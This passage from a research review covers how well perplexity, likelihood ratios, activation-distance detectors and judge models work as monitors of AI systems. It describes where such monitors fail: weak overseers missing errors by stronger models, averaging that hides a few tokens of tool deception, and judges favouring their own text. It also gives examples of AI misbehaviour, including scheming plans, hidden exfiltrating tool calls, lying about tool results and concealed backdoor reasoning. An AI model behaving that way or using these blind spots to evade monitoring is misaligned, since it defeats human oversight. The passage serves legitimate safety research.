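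Using a model to check its own answers is worse still. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. The odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had written the answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were.

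### When the overseer is weaker than the writer

In every pair that Gorbett and Jana tested, the scoring model was at least as accurate as the model that wrote the text. The scoring model would be the less accurate one if a company monitored its best model with an older or cheaper one, or if someone oversaw a model more capable than any they control.

Their results hint at what happens when the scoring model is less accurate than the writer, but they don't show how far performance falls. On MMLU, the scoring model's lead in accuracy barely correlated with the AUROC (0.12), which suggests that being different from the writer mattered more than being better. On TriviaQA the correlation was 0.63, so a more accurate scoring model did help there. When OLMo scored Mistral's answers on MMLU, where both were 56% accurate, the AUROC was only 0.584.

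A simple calculation shows why it could fall substantially. Suppose the overseer answers each question itself and flags the writer's answer whenever the two differ. Assume the overseer is equally accurate whether the writer is right or wrong, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. The table shows the results for 100 questions.

| Writer's accuracy | Overseer's accuracy | Errors caught | False alarms |
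|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 37.6 of 40 | 6 |
| 90% | 60% | 7.6 of 10 | 36 |

The weak overseer still catches most of the errors, but more than four in five of the answers it flags are correct. In practice, it would probably be less accurate on the questions a strong writer gets wrong, and so would catch fewer errors. Kim and colleagues saw a related problem when they used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were counted as wrong wherever the first model was mistaken.

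The nearest test with probabilities is in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), which explores a slightly different idea. It describes using an open model as a proxy for a closed one whose probabilities are unavailable. The proxy should resemble the model that wrote the text, because it is meant to approximate that model's own uncertainty, whereas Gorbett and Jana's method needs a scoring model that differs from the writer so that the two don't make the same mistakes.

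Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, used weaker models as proxies for GPT-4. On 12 sets of questions, GPT-4 had an accuracy of 73.5% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had 58.8%. Llama 2 answered each question, and they used the probability it gave to its own answer to predict whether GPT-4's answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.657. Asking GPT-4 to state its confidence did about as well, at 0.646, and combining the two raised the figure to 0.699. The combination helped partly because GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 on half the questions, and Llama 2's probabilities could still rank those questions.

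So a weaker model's probabilities contain some information about a stronger model's errors. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that this is because Llama 2's probabilities can reflect how hard a question is even when Llama 2 can't answer it. They found that a proxy worked better when it tended to get the same questions right as the model that wrote the answers. For GPT-4, the correlation in correctness was 0.39 with the larger Llama 2 and 0.19 with the 13-billion-parameter version.

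But Llama 2 never scored GPT-4's tokens. Its confidence would be the same whether GPT-4 answered 1941 or 1942, so this method can flag questions GPT-4 is more likely to get wrong but can't show whether a given answer is right. Cross-model perplexity is meant to do that, but it's still an open question whether it works when the model that wrote the answer is stronger than the one scoring it.

Experiments with written verdicts do include weak overseers, and the results are discouraging. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each checker wrote out its reasoning before deciding whether a solution was correct. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the checkers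 showed the same pattern, and it held in all three subjects.

In their wrong solutions, weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Likelihoods should also have trouble exposing this kind of error, because every step after the mistake should be fairly easy to predict. Using GPT-4o instead of Qwen2.5-7B to check strong models' solutions made little difference, and filtering with either one raised the share of correct solutions by at most 10 percentage points.

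*Hard2Verify* (2025), a test built on difficult open-ended mathematics, reports a similar result with more capable models. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of three checkers, labelled almost every step "correct" and could not identify the errors of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three checkers were better at spotting Claude's errors than those of the two stronger models.

### The likelihood ratio as a measure of quality

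Since preference training raises the probability of responses that people like, the change in a response's probability can also serve as a quality score. If $p_\theta$ is the trained model and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, the implicit reward is

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the log-likelihood difference used earlier to detect machine text, multiplied by the constant $\beta$. For an exactly trained model, it equals the true reward minus $\beta \log Z(x)$, a term that depends only on the prompt. It can therefore rank two answers to the same prompt, but a threshold that works for one prompt may not work for another.

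The usual alternative is a reward head, a set of weights $u$ that developers add to a language model. It turns the activations $h_{x,y}$ at the end of the response into a single number:

$$r_{\text{head}}(x,y) = u^{\top} h_{x,y}$$

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the two. They started both from the same language model and trained them on the same pairs of responses, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$). Training minimised the same loss for both, where $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability:

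$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

In the simplest experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four preferred responses that agreed and four dispreferred ones that disagreed. After training, the reward head and the implicit reward both ranked every pair correctly, even for new prompts. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the reward head still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The implicit reward had therefore learned to prefer disagreement when the wording was new.

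The cause is in how training changes each kind of reward. Suppose that the activations stay fixed and training takes one small step on a single pair. The head's reward for some other response $\bar{y}$ to a prompt $\bar{x}$ then changes by

$$\Delta r_{\text{head}}(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \eta\, g\; h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}}^{\top}\big(h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $g$ is a positive number. The reward rises if the response's activations are more like those of the preferred response than those of the rejected one. Activations reflect meaning to a large extent, so a paraphrase of the preferred response gets a higher reward too.

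The corresponding formula for the implicit reward also depends on whether the two responses contain the same tokens. Probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so raising the probability of the preferred response's words lowers that of the most likely alternatives, which are often the words a paraphrase would use. Lowering the probability of the rejected response's words has the opposite effect on its paraphrases. For single-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that training never changes the difference in implicit reward between two tokens that were not in the training data, so the implicit reward still ranks new tokens no better than chance.

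They then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on two more realistic datasets, one of general chat responses and one of mathematics solutions. The table shows how often each kind of reward ranked a pair correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on | Reward head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Reworded or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
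| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward does worst when the subject stays the same and the wording changes. A monitor is likely to encounter this, since two companies' chatbots may give the same answer in quite different styles. When the subject changed, the implicit reward did as well as the reward head or better, and Razin and colleagues leave open why. An overseer therefore can't assume that a reward head is safer on unfamiliar material.

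The group also tested a third kind of reward, in which developers train the model to answer whether a response is good and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. It behaved much like the reward head. Gorbett and Jana got near-chance results from a similar question, but their models didn't have this training, so the results don't show that asking the question can't work.

Some researchers had suspected that the implicit reward does badly because the same model has to learn both to write good answers and to recognise them. Razin and colleagues show that a model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. If training raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a trillion to three in a trillion, the implicit reward for that answer rises because it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, but the model will still almost never write it.

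They confirmed this with a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. The solver must find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. After training, a model with 1 billion parameters used the implicit reward to tell correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of new cases, though it could not write a single correct route itself. A model's likelihoods can therefore judge answers that the model is too weak to produce, at least after training on labelled examples. A short program can supply the labels for this puzzle, but someone overseeing a stronger model on open-ended work may have no reliable way to get them.

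## Using perplexity to flag unfamiliar behaviour

Developers have no labelled examples of failures they did not foresee, but they can easily collect safe conversations. An out-of-distribution detector learns from safe conversations alone and gives a high score to anything that differs from them. It is meant to flag new failures even when a guard model labels them safe.

### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues built MOOD (short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution) in 2026 to test this. Existing guard models have been through so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure they have not met. The group therefore trained its own guard models on a deliberately narrow set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure outside it:

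- Jailbreaks: the user disguises a harmful request, for example by swapping each letter for the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and the assistant complies.
- Missing tools: the assistant misuses a software function or lies about its result. Asked to order a pizza, it runs a mortgage calculator.
- Hidden tool calls: asked whether 17 is prime, the assistant also emails the user's profile and conversation log to someone and doesn't mention it.
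- Insecure code: the assistant writes a program with a security hole.
- Scheming: the assistant writes out a secret plan to harm the user, then a friendly reply.
- Extreme sycophancy: the assistant smothers the user in praise.
- Controlling: the assistant gives subtly damaging advice, such as telling a shopper with no receipt to exaggerate and make a scene.

A judge model searched the training conversations for each of these properties and usually found it in less than 1% of them. The highest rate was 7.8%, for controlling behaviour, and the researchers attribute most of the matches to the judge's mistakes. The test conversations were similar to the training ones in length and reading difficulty, so a detector could not succeed by measuring those.

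All the recall figures below use the threshold mentioned earlier, which flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

### Two detectors and a weighted sum

The group built the perplexity detector by training a base model further on safe conversations, using both the users' messages and the assistant's. A new conversation's score is its mean per-token perplexity under this model.

The second detector uses activations instead of token probabilities. It fits a bell curve in many dimensions to the activations $h$ that safe conversations produce, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The score of a new conversation is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

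$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

This measures distance relative to how much safe conversations vary in each direction, so a step of a given size counts for more in a direction where they vary less. The detector worked best with the guard model's activations at the last token, which the model uses to compute its verdict. Average recall with these activations was 44.8%, compared with 39.3% to 40.6% for five other choices of model and tokens.

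Either detector can be added to the guard model's score:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The group chose the largest weight $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. This kept the unfamiliar failures out of the tuning.

### What the detectors caught

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model.

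| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe text | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
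| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The averages include the familiar unsafe text. Over the seven unfamiliar failures alone, the averages are 31.3%, 36.3%, 38.1% and 39.2%, so even the best monitor missed about three fifths on average.

Perplexity raised average recall by 0.2 to 5.4 percentage points across six models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families. The smallest gain was on the largest Gemma model, and Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit that model. With both detectors, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 36.7% recall, slightly more than the 36.0% of a guard model with 32 billion parameters and no detector.

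Using several guard models did not help. The group trained five and took the highest of their scores, but average recall was only 37.1% because the five gave very similar scores. More varied training data helped with some failures. When the guard model's training data also included the other six kinds of failure, its recall on scheming rose from 37.1% to 81.6%, but its recall on insecure code reached only 1.9%.

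### How averaging hides a few odd tokens

Feng and colleagues looked at the perplexity of individual tokens to see why the detector caught sycophancy but not deception about tools. Extravagant praise runs through a whole sycophantic reply, so many of its tokens have high perplexity. A conversation with a wrong or dishonest tool call has very few such tokens, so they barely raise the conversation's average.

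In a made-up example, safe conversations average 2 bits of surprisal per token, and a monitor flags any conversation that averages more than 2.7 bits, as only 1% of safe ones do. If a 500-token conversation includes a ten-token false report about a tool, at 12 bits per token, and the rest averages 2 bits, the mean is 2.2 bits and the monitor passes it. If half the tokens are instead flattery averaging only 4 bits, the mean is 3 bits and the monitor flags the conversation.

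Adding perplexity reduced recall on the two kinds of tool deception to 0.1%. Tool calls follow a fixed format, which probably makes these conversations easier to predict than many safe ones. Safe conversations with high perplexity raise the combined score's threshold, so the tool conversations fall below it.

Averaging activations causes the same difficulty. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with texts of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. In familiar texts, one token is near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar texts, one is near (−1, 1) and the other near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average close to (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average can't separate them.

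Their method replaces the plain average of the token activations $z_s$ with a weighted one:

$$\bar z = \sum_s a_s z_s, \qquad a_s = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top} z_s)}{\sum_{r}\exp(\beta\, w^{\top} z_{r})}$$

Training on familiar text sets the vector $w$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that match $w$. With $w = (1, 1)$ and a large $\beta$, nearly all the weight in a familiar text goes to the token near $(1, 1)$, so $w^{\top}\bar z$ is about 2. In a foreign text, $w^{\top}\bar z$ is about 0.

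The group tested detectors on a model trained to summarise BBC news, giving it articles and conversations from four other sources. The model's perplexity on its own summaries had an average AUROC of 0.638, compared with 0.860 for Mahalanobis distance on averaged activations and 0.964 for the weighted method. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.417, worse than guessing. Such summarisers have been known to answer a CNN article with the stock sentence "All images are copyrighted", which a model could easily give a low perplexity. However, the weighted method needs activations from the model that wrote the summary.

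### Harmless but strange, harmful but ordinary

The guard model alone flagged none of MOOD's safe Swahili conversations. It wrongly flagged 10.9% of them when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance.

After the group added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector, it flagged only 7.6%, and average recall on the unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can therefore remove such false alarms easily once they have checked that the text is harmless. But somebody has to notice each new kind of harmless text first. The experiment also had no harmful Swahili conversations, which the 20 examples might have made look more familiar too. (What a false positive rate of this size means for a working service depends on how much of its traffic is unfamiliar.)

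Harmful text can also look more ordinary than harmless text. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) measured how far each message was from normal messages, using features that describe how activations change from layer to layer. On hate speech, this distance had an AUROC of 0.444, so hateful messages tended to look less anomalous than normal ones. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so the features did contain information about which messages were hateful.

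The reason is similar to the way KL divergence and entropy combine in a likelihood score. For a group of texts with centre $\nu$ and covariance $C$, the average squared distance from the reference centre $\mu$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[d^2] = (\nu-\mu)^{\top}P(\nu-\mu) + \mathrm{tr}(PC)$$

where $P$ is approximately the inverse covariance of the reference texts. The first term is the distance between the centres, and the second is the spread of the group. The hateful messages had a more distant centre but were so alike that their average distance came out smaller. The reversal did not occur everywhere, and the same score ranked spam and jailbreaks correctly in most tests.

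Text length can make a detector look better than it is. Saghir also adapted an earlier method that had an AUROC of 0.919 on spam text messages. The AUROC fell to 0.530 when the test compared only spam and normal messages of similar length. MOOD's check on length makes its results less likely to have this problem.

Some researchers have tested activation detectors on "quirky" models, which developers train to behave differently in certain situations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that plain Mahalanobis distance did better than a variant that adjusts the distance relative to a background. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* describes its results as discouraging. A Llama model's behaviour was clearly anomalous on several datasets, but the detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, did not reliably flag it.

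### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

MOOD's perplexity detector relies on one fine-tuned model. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare the fine-tuned model with the base model it came from:

$$S(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

Fine-tuning on legal documents, for example, should make other legal documents much more probable, so they get a low score. A high score suggests that the text is foreign. Subtracting one model's log-likelihood from the other's cancels the writer's entropy, as explained earlier. The base model serves as a model of foreign text in general, which assumes that such text is still meaningful human language.

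One test used Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on old internet newsgroup posts, to recognise sentences from film reviews as foreign. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008 and the ratio had 1.000. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low score to length, since the posts were far longer than the sentences and every extra token lowers the total log-likelihood. But an AUROC of 0.008 is a nearly perfect ranking in reverse, so length alone could have separated the two collections, which makes this an easy test for the ratio to score perfectly on.

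They also ran harder tests in which familiar and foreign text came from the same collection. On requests to a voice assistant, where weather and restaurant bookings were the foreign subjects, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.912 to 0.993. On a collection with 150 familiar kinds of request, the ratio raised it from 0.821 to 0.917, but catching 95% of the foreign requests still meant flagging 38% of the familiar ones.

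The ratio gave mixed results on spam. With a model fine-tuned only on legitimate messages, it raised the AUROC from 0.721 to 0.991 on Enron's emails but lowered it from 0.960 to 0.866 on text messages. Spammers often misspell words on purpose, so their messages are also improbable under the base model, and subtracting its log-likelihood removes much of the evidence. When the group used a second model fine-tuned on spam as the reference, the AUROC rose to 1.000, but this requires examples of the kind of spam to be caught.

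The ratio also did badly on short questions. One test used it to separate general yes-or-no questions from school mathematics problems, which were the familiar material for MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 for mathematics. Computed on the questions alone, the ratio had an AUROC of only 0.054. Zhang and colleagues say that such questions are too brief to be informative, but that would better explain a value near 0.5 than one near 0, which means the ratio usually ranked the two kinds of question the wrong way round. When they had MetaMath answer each question and computed the ratio on the answer, given the question, the AUROC rose to 0.716. MetaMath sometimes put unnecessary mathematics into its answers, but even its sensible answers to general questions were more typical of ordinary Llama 2.

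Two years later, *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) still used the ratio as the main baseline for a detector that tracks which features are active in successive layers of Gemma 2. The detector was competitive with the ratio on three collections of similar texts, but with the smaller of the paper's two models it did much worse on the collection with 150 kinds of request.

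*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) uses a ratio to keep a chatbot to its subject. A small guide model $G$, trained on that subject, scores each answer $y$ without seeing the user's prompt $x$. The system returns the answer only if

$$\log\frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \leq kN$$

where $L$ is the chatbot's probability, $N$ is the number of tokens and $k$ is a chosen constant. Otherwise it samples again, up to $T$ times, and then declines to answer. Suppose the chatbot gives every token a probability of 0.1. If the guide gives 0.05 per token to an answer on the subject and 0.01 to one off it, the log ratio is 0.69 per token for the first and 2.30 for the second. The total grows with length, so the limit has to grow as well.

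This rule gives a guarantee against hostile prompts. The system can return $y$ only if $L(y \mid x)$ is at most $e^{kN}G(y)$, so for any prompt, the chance of returning it in $T$ attempts is at most $T e^{kN}G(y)$. With $k = 1.5$, if the guide gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.01, the chance of returning that answer is at most about $10^{-27}$ per attempt. The guarantee is weak for harmful text that resembles text on the permitted subject, because the guide may give it a high probability.

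### Safety as closeness to known safe text

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) object that the likelihood ratio needs two large models and assumes that the base model covers every anomaly. They use the positions of texts in embedding space instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and similar texts have embeddings close together.

The method starts from about 40,000 safe prompts and three embedding models. It draws a ball around each safe prompt, just large enough to contain that prompt's nearest safe neighbours. For a new text, it checks whether any of these balls contain the text, and how many do. It also draws a ball around the new text, sized by its nearest neighbours among the other texts under test, and counts the safe prompts inside. A model fitted to the same measurements of safe text gives the anomaly score. Half the measurements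 depend on the other texts under test, so a text's score can change with the batch.

Ganguly and colleagues report the share of safe texts the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful ones. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, the better of the detector's two versions flagged 2.0% of safe texts, compared with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a guard model. The detector did much worse on some collections of harmful requests. Its two versions flagged 58.5% and 67.0% of safe texts on HarmBench, where a guard model from the Llama family flagged 36.0%, and 81.4% and 87.6% on XSTest.

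In these comparisons, the safe texts came from collections of chatbot instructions and the harmful texts came from other collections. A detector can separate offensive tweets from instructions using only the features that mark them as tweets. Harmful requests look more like the safe instructions, which would explain why false alarms are more common with them. The low false-alarm rate on tweets is therefore weak evidence that the method detects offensiveness.

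### Looking for hidden reasoning with a smaller model

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read it, but the model may do some of its reasoning in its activations and leave those steps out of the text. In *Efficiently Detecting Hidden Reasoning with a Small Predictor Model* (2025), Ivanova, Wong and colleagues tested whether these gaps show up as high perplexity under a smaller model. A missing step should make the next one harder to predict.

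Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the reasoning while solving programming problems, and QwQ-32B, an open model, scored it. In 473 honest examples, Claude just solved the problem. In another 473, it was told to hide a backdoor that would make the program give a wrong answer on a secret input. The group discarded 158 of these because Claude had not schemed.

Two methods imitated hidden reasoning. The first randomly deleted each piece of text with a probability of 20%, 40% or 60%. In the second, Claude cut the passages about the backdoor from the scheming examples, which removed 26% of the text on average.

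Mean perplexity rose with the share of deleted text and was 20% higher for scheming than for honest reasoning. However, the scores overlapped too much to classify a single example by its perplexity. Scheming examples with the backdoor passages removed had a mean perplexity between those of the other two groups. These examples most closely resemble a model that conceals its plans, but perplexity was little better than chance at distinguishing them from honest reasoning.

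A method that uses more compute did better. QwQ-32B guessed each next sentence, and Claude judged whether the guess matched the real sentence's meaning. The share of correct guesses separated honest reasoning from the cut scheming examples with an AUROC of 0.925. Perplexity depends on a sentence's wording even when its meaning is easy to predict, and comparing meanings avoids much of that noise.

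The 20% difference may have little to do with gaps. QwQ-32B was given at most the ordinary programming task, so any mention of a backdoor was unexpected, as any abrupt change of subject would be. Ivanova and colleagues add that smaller models rarely scheme, which may make such text less predictable to them. Claude may also have failed to cut some of the scheming passages, and its cuts may be cruder than the omissions of a model that hides its reasoning. Outside an experiment, a small change to the prompt or to the weights of the model that wrote the text could shift the average just as much.

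Including the programming task in QwQ-32B's context made almost no difference to the scores, which surprised the group. This may be because reasoning often restates the problem, which soon gives the scoring model much of the missing context. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), five of seven scoring models gave their own reasoning a higher average perplexity than other models' reasoning, so a high score does not necessarily mean that another model wrote the reasoning.

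Ivanova and colleagues advise against adopting either method yet, but they point out that perplexity might require no extra computation in some services. To speed up a large model, some companies have a small "drafter" model propose tokens for the large one to accept or reject, so the drafter's probabilities are already available. But developers often train a drafter to imitate the large model, so it may also give a high probability to the suspicious steps the monitor is meant to catch.

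## When a judge model favours text that is familiar or its own

Many monitors act on the written verdict of a judge model, which is a language model prompted to assess the text, and never compute a likelihood. But the judge processes the text with the same network that would compute its likelihood, so how predictable the text is could still affect the verdict.

### The perplexity hypothesis

Judge models often prefer their own answers to those of other models. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which a person compared two models' responses to the same message. Eight of the models that wrote the responses also served as judges, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. The group compared two rates of agreement with people:

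$$\text{bias} = \Pr(\text{judge picks its own} \mid \text{people prefer it}) - \Pr(\text{judge picks the other} \mid \text{people prefer it})$$

GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred GPT-4's response, but in only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other one. The difference between these rates gives it a bias of 0.520, the highest of the eight models. Three of the weaker models had slightly negative values.

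Even a fair judge would get a positive score on this measure if its own responses were usually better. Suppose the judge's responses are better in 90% of pairs, and people and the judge each identify the better response 90% of the time, independently of each other. The judge then agrees with people in 89% of the pairs where they prefer its response and in 50% of the others, which gives a score of 0.39. People preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of its pairs, so much of the 0.520 score could have arisen this way.

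Wataoka and colleagues attribute self-preference to judges overrating any text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity under that model, so the judge would favour it even without any information about the author.

To test this, they computed the difference in perplexity between the two responses in each pair and grouped pairs with similar differences. In each group, they compared how often the judge preferred the first response with how often people did. The comparison with people matters because good writing may also be easy to predict, so a sound judge could prefer low-perplexity text to some extent. For four of the six judges, perplexity affected the verdict more than it affected people's votes. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same effect. For a given difference in perplexity, the four judges also chose their own responses about as often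 as other models' responses.

Wataoka and colleagues left GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 out of this test because they could not get perplexities for them. One of their examples suggests that something other than familiarity may affect GPT-4's verdicts. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 said it couldn't see physical objects and then gave the list, while GPT-3.5 gave only the list. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred the response with the disclaimer. This could be a preference for familiar text, or for a policy on how assistants should answer.

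### Self-preference at similar perplexity

If the hypothesis is right, self-preference should disappear when the judge's own text and other models' text are equally predictable. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) came close to testing this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their judges graded each output against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. A program could check every criterion in two of the three tests, IFEval (instructions such as "no commas") and LiveCodeBench (programming problems with tests that the code must pass). The third, HealthBench, has medical conversations with more subjective criteria, for which they used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference.

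They measured how often a judge passed criteria that an output had actually failed:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 passed 38% of its own failures and an average of 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of about 20, where 1 would mean no self-preference. The ratio is this high partly because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. On only the tests that both GPT-5 and one similarly capable model had failed, the ratio was between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. Most of the other judges had ratios between 0.8 and 2.2.

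For each of the nine judges with open weights, the group ranked all the outputs by perplexity under that judge and recomputed the ratio in each quarter of the ranking. They also asked each judge whether it had written each output, using a separate prompt.

| Test | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Own work recognised | Own work not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
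| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The LiveCodeBench result is evidence that perplexity does not fully explain self-preference. The remaining self-preference is tiny on HealthBench and absent on IFEval, which fits the perplexity explanation. A quarter of the outputs is a broad group, and a judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable ones within it. The other three quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable ratios.

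Recognition made a large difference on code, but it may depend on how predictable the text is. The LiveCodeBench ratio across all twelve judges also varied with length, from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs to 5.32 for the longest. Pombal and colleagues did not separate the effects of recognition, predictability and length, so their results can't show that recognition causes the leniency.

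### Choosing between answers in two languages

In *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), judge models chose between a right and a wrong answer to an exam question, with one answer in English and the other in another language. Although the prompt instructed them to ignore the language, most still favoured English answers when the question was in English. This could be because judges prefer familiar text and English is easier for them to predict.

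The group tested that idea by comparing the difference in perplexity between the two answers with how strongly the judge preferred one of them. To reduce the effect of wording on perplexity, they first had the judge answer the question in its own words. GPT-4.1 then rewrote each exam answer in that phrasing, and they measured perplexity only on the words that carried the answer.

For M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge text in many languages, the correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4. In a simple linear model, perplexity would therefore explain about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Adding language as a predictor improved the predictions, most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

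These figures probably understate familiarity's influence. Zhou and colleagues warn that the rewriting may have added noise to the perplexities, which would weaken the correlation. The tokeniser may also split Yoruba words into many more pieces than English ones, which would distort the comparison, though the language term may partly correct for that.

### Judges from the same family

A company might avoid self-preference by using another model as the judge, but the two models may still be closely related. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each judge compared text from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, but never assessed its own text. Together, the judges made 9,312 judgements.

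Each comparison shares one point between two responses. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average support that judges from family $j$ give to responses from family $c$. An obvious measure of family preference is the support a judge gives its own family minus the support it gives the other three:

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = \frac{4}{3}\,(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

Here $b_f$ is the general strength of the family's responses and $\gamma_{ff}$ is the extra support from a judge of the same family. Strong models therefore look biased even when they are not, much as GPT-4 might in the earlier experiment. The better comparison keeps the responses the same and changes the judge:

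$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \frac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}$$

By the first measure, Qwen favoured its own family by 16 percentage points, while Yi showed almost no such preference. By the second, Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 points, Gemma by 8.4 and Llama by 3.4, an average of 6.7 points. Adjusting for the votes of people who did not know which model wrote each response did not reduce the effect.

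The judges also gave each token in text from their own family about twice the probability, on average, that they gave tokens in other text. When the group added this likelihood advantage to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. This is the best support for the perplexity hypothesis among the 2026 results, although the likelihoods covered only the first 400 characters of each response. It does not show that predictability causes the preference, because similar training could both make same-family text easier to predict and make the judge favour it. Awuni and colleagues suggest testing this directly by changing how predictable a response is while keeping its quality the same.

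The order of the responses had a more visible effect than family. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The group counted these pairs as ties, which may have hidden some of the family preference.

A judge may favour a related model even when the two have different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges favour models that are functionally similar to them. Such models may also share the judge's mistakes, so the judge could be less able to spot an error and more inclined to approve the answer containing it.

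These studies suggest that likelihood has some influence on verdicts, which varies with the judge and the task. An overseer therefore can't assume that asking a model for a verdict avoids the problems of scoring text by likelihood, because the model may still judge a fluent, familiar error leniently.

### When the text is in the judge's own turn

A coding assistant may write a program and then, in the same conversation, get a request to review it. Here the model is the author, and the conversation also presents the program as the model's work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, varied these two conditions separately. Their ten models rated code and other actions in three formats:

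- Fresh context: the action appears in a user's message in a new conversation.
- Previous turn: the action appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Same turn: the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

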